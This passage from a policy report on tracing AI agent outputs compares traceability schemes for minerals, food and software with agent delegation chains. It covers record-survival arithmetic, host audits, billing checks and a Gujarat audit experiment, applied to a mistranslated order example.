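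## What the cases share and what carries over to AI agents

The translation firm can't fix the fault, or prove that the reseller supplied the wrong model, until someone identifies the model that misread the valve quantity. The minerals, food and software cases provide some evidence about which records survive until an investigator needs them.

| | Conflict minerals | Food | Software | Agent chains |
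|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies trace | Four metals | Lots of listed foods | Components of a program | Actions, permissions and outputs |
| Who records | The final company, from its suppliers' answers | Every company that handles the lot | The program's maker | Each operator and host, mostly by choice |
| How far back | To the smelter, and to the mine where tags exist | To the farm or fishing boat | All components under US guidance, direct ones under EU law | Usually one hand-over |
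| Who checks | Private auditors, at the smelter | Regulators, mostly after people fall ill | Customers, if anyone | Researchers and a few customers |
| Who pays | Final companies and their suppliers | Food companies | Software makers | Operators, hosts and anyone who runs tests |
| Usual way of cheating | An approved mine's tag on other ore | A false label, or cheap goods in a genuine lot | A missing component, though most known cases look like mistakes | A cheaper model under the expected name |

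In all four cases, later records repeat what is in the earliest one, whether true or false. Tests of the product itself, such as DNA tests of meat or statistical tests of a model's answers, have been better at exposing false records.

The food rule is the only one of the older schemes that makes both sender and receiver record each hand-over. If one side loses its record, an investigator may still be able to use the other's.

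### The arithmetic of depth

If each hand-over has a chance *p* of being fully recorded, and a chain has *n* hand-overs, then:

chance of a complete chain = *pⁿ*

| Chance for each hand-over | Four hand-overs | Ten hand-overs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% |
| 80% | 41% | 11% |

The order example has four hand-overs, so each would need a 98.7% chance of being recorded for the whole chain to be complete 95% of the time. If sender and receiver each keep a usable record 80% of the time, at least one record exists for 96% of hand-overs, and a chain of four is complete 85% of the time, compared with 41% if only one side keeps records.

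The formula assumes that gaps are independent, so a gap at one hand-over doesn't change the chance of a gap at another. This fails if the companies share a cause of gaps, such as the same logging service or the same 30-day deletion period, because their records then tend to survive or disappear together. In the extreme case, where they always do, a chain with an 80% chance of a surviving record at each hand-over would be complete 80% of the time.

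Independence also fails, more seriously, when a company has something to hide. Suppose the reseller's record is missing for 5% of ordinary requests but for half of those in which it swapped the model. If each of the other three hand-overs has a 95% chance of being recorded, the chain is complete for only 43% of the swapped requests. An average over all requests would therefore overstate how often tracing works when it matters.

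### Model hosts as control points

A few large companies own much of the computing power for AI, so auditors could concentrate on them as they do on smelters. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 67% of companies' spending on cloud infrastructure that quarter. However, these figures don't show who runs which model on those companies' computers. A small host may rent its chips from Amazon, and Amazon may not know which models the host runs.

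Hosts already hold some of the necessary records. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing agents to their owners through hosts' logs, which link each call to a customer account. It points out that malicious operators use hosted models too, because these models are convenient and powerful. For instance, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. But when a customer buys through a reseller, the host's log identifies only the reseller.

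One model developer already checks the outside hosts that run its model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says users reported odd test scores for its open model K2 Thinking. Many of these came from wrong settings, but further tests showed widespread differences between outside hosts and the official service. The developer then published a set of tests that anyone can run on a host, and it plans a public ranking. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

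Open models also limit what control points can achieve, because anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that having computing companies keep records and verify customers for regulators is necessary but insufficient. In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS reports that its researchers and the company Censys found 175,108 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries over 293 days, all running Ollama, a program for using open models on one's own computer. Almost half offered tool calling, which an agent needs in order to act. Depending on the method, the researchers could not classify 16% or 19% of the infrastructure. The count also excludes private servers that the scan couldn't reach.

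Control points therefore work for companies that want to be traceable. The wholesaler could require its suppliers to use only audited hosts, much as a laptop maker can insist on audited smelters. But that requirement would not have stopped MJ Rathbun's operator from running a model at home.

### Declared gaps and tracing drills

The labels "unknown" and "withheld" from the software guidance would work for agents, but agent logs also need a label for cases where no hand-over took place, like the "unbound" mark in Mishra and Sharad's gateway.

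Every company knows whom it pays, so contracts could forbid suppliers from listing their own direct suppliers as "unknown". The reseller could still honestly write "withheld" instead of naming its host.

Tracing drills, like Walmart's timed search for the origin of its mangoes, are easier to arrange for AI agents than for fruit. The wholesaler could pick an old output at random and give the research firm 24 hours to identify the model that produced it. Each supplier would have to ask the next, which might take a few hours of staff time.

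A drill should trace an output about as old as incidents usually are when someone notices them, because a drill on yesterday's output would not reveal that a company deletes its logs too soon. A single success proves little. If 20 randomly chosen outputs are all traceable, the wholesaler can be 95% confident that at least 86% of its outputs are. A drill can't establish that the records are true, and it ends at the first company that refuses to answer.

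### Comparing bills with records

Hosts usually charge by the token, so invoices allow a version of the quantity check that organic inspectors use:

unexplained tokens = tokens sold under a model's name − tokens of that model bought from hosts

Suppose a reseller sold 100 million tokens of a named model in a month but bought only 70 million. The other 30 million came from somewhere else. There may be an innocent explanation, such as stored answers to repeated questions, but an auditor would know to ask about the difference. To find it, the auditor would need the reseller's sales records and its invoices from every host.

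An operator can also compare its bills with its logs. If the research firm's agent logged 12 model calls and the host charged for 13, one call is missing from the log. This could reveal a helper that never appeared in the delegation chain, provided the firm paid for it.

A bill can be false even when the totals match. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a broker that charges twice for one genuine call and leaves out another. The paper's protocol, TokenProv, has the broker and the model provider both sign a record of each call the provider accepts. An auditor then checks that every accepted call has exactly one receipt on the bill.

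In tests with eight model calls per request, the protocol added 54 to 66 ms of processing while the user waited, and the evidence took up about 140 KiB per request. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds, but it did not catch every form of collusion between companies. When the broker and provider colluded, it caught them in all 500 trials because the agent's software still held a signed record that contradicted theirs. When that software helped the broker hide calls, the auditor accepted all 500 false accounts.

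The token counts may also be false. According to *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), an auditor with access to the model needs only about 70 queries to reliably flag a provider that misreports token counts.

Quantity checks are good at finding missing or invented calls but of little use for finding wrong answers, because a translation that turns "400,0" into 4,000 can cost the same as a correct one. They would also miss a host that swapped the model but billed consistently for the one it claimed to run.

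### Where the comparison breaks down

A laptop maker can survey its suppliers once a year because they change slowly, but an agent can assemble a chain in seconds and never use it again. Mishra and Sharad note that agents given the same request may call different tools, return to earlier steps after a failure or divide the work in ways nobody anticipated. If the wholesaler repeated the valve task, the research agent might read the German terms itself and never call a translation tool. A list drawn up in advance therefore can't replace a record made during the task.

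A false digital record is as easy to sign as a true one, so Liu and Yu's design depends on each company's software faithfully signing what it releases. A mineral smuggler, by contrast, needs a real bag of ore for each false tag, and a laboratory can test the ore. Depositing a hash with an outside party when an output is produced makes digital fraud harder, because a company would have to falsify the record before knowing whether anyone would investigate the output.

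Hashes are also less useful for hosted models than for installed software, because the customer never receives the file. The host can publish a hash without revealing the weights, as TokenProv requires. But outsiders need hardware attestation, or an auditor with access to the host's systems, to confirm that the hash belongs to the running model.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

An auditor is of little use if it has a reason to please the company it inspects. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly reports from outside auditors, whom the factories chose and paid. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

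The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 under the existing system and placed 233 under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than it cost to take the measurements properly.
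- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

To compare the two systems, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules.

| | Old system | New system |
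|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but the repeat checks showed that 59% did. The new rules reduced false reporting without ending it. The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

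Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules. This is good evidence that the incentives changed the reports, since a better choice of auditors can't explain the difference. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants received all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, random assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

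Gujarat kept much of the package. Its regulator introduced random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also attributes the reform to the experiment. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that also require random assignment but leave the fees to separate guidelines.

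A similar arrangement for model hosts would need a body that assigns auditors and a fund that pays them, perhaps financed by a levy on hosts' sales. Auditors would have to buy access through ordinary-looking accounts, because a host that recognised them could send their requests to the genuine model. They would also need trusted access to closed models for comparison and permission to inspect hosts' logs. A second auditor would have to repeat some tests within days, before the host had reason to change its setup.

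Kimi's tests don't meet these conditions. The hosts don't choose or pay the tester, but the tester competes with them by selling access to the same model. It also gives hosts early access so they can check their systems, which helps honest hosts fix errors but makes the tests less of a surprise.

The computing might be affordable. Kimi's full set used 240 GPU-hours, which would cost $720 at an assumed $3 per hour. Testing one model at each of 20 hosts every month, with one test in five repeated, would take 288 tests a year and cost about $207,000, plus the auditors' wages.

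Enforcement would be harder to copy. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants, so the plants had reason to worry about a bad report. Without such a regulator, the main penalty for a model host would be losing customers who insist on audited suppliers.

### The smallest set of records for the order example

Three records could have identified the translation model:

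| Who keeps it | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Wholesaler | The order number and the identifier of the research firm's answer |
| Research firm | That identifier, the German terms and the exact translation, with the time |
| Model host | A hash of each output, the time, and the model and version that produced it |

The wholesaler would start with its order and ask the research firm for the translation. The firm's copy would already contain the figure of 4,000. An investigator would then give the text to the main hosts, and each would check whether it had released exactly that text at about that time. A text as long as a set of sales terms is unlikely to match by accident.

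This search skips the translation firm and the reseller, much as a lot code lets a food investigator skip the distributors. Assuming the wholesaler keeps its own record, only two other records have to survive. If each has an 80% chance of surviving, the search can succeed 64% of the time, compared with 41% for a complete chain of four hand-overs. The search doesn't need delegation tokens or records of the agents' reasoning, although an investigator would need some of them to establish who authorised the order.

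Most of the cost is staff time. Suppose the research firm buys a million translations a year, each with 20 KB of text, and the other two records take 600 bytes each. Storing about 21 GB for a year would cost roughly $6 at $0.025 per GB per month. If each of the three companies needs ten working days to set up its records, at $800 a day, setup would cost $24,000. Four drills a year, each taking two hours per company at $100 an hour, would add $2,400. The first year would cost about $26,400, or 2.6 cents per translation. With only 10,000 translations, it would cost $2.64 each, which may be more than the translation itself.

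Hosts would have to agree to answer investigators who aren't their customers. They might reasonably limit this to documented incidents, since the same search could reveal whether a person had used AI to write a private letter. A host's record is only the host's own statement about which model ran, so it would need support from random audits or hardware attestation.

The search fails if the translation tool changes even one character of the host's output, for instance by tidying the layout, or if the reseller used a host that nobody thought to ask. To cover these cases, the translation firm and the reseller would each have to record which incoming request led to which outgoing one. On the same assumptions, that would add $17,600 in the first year, and the result would again depend on whether the reseller was willing to name its host.
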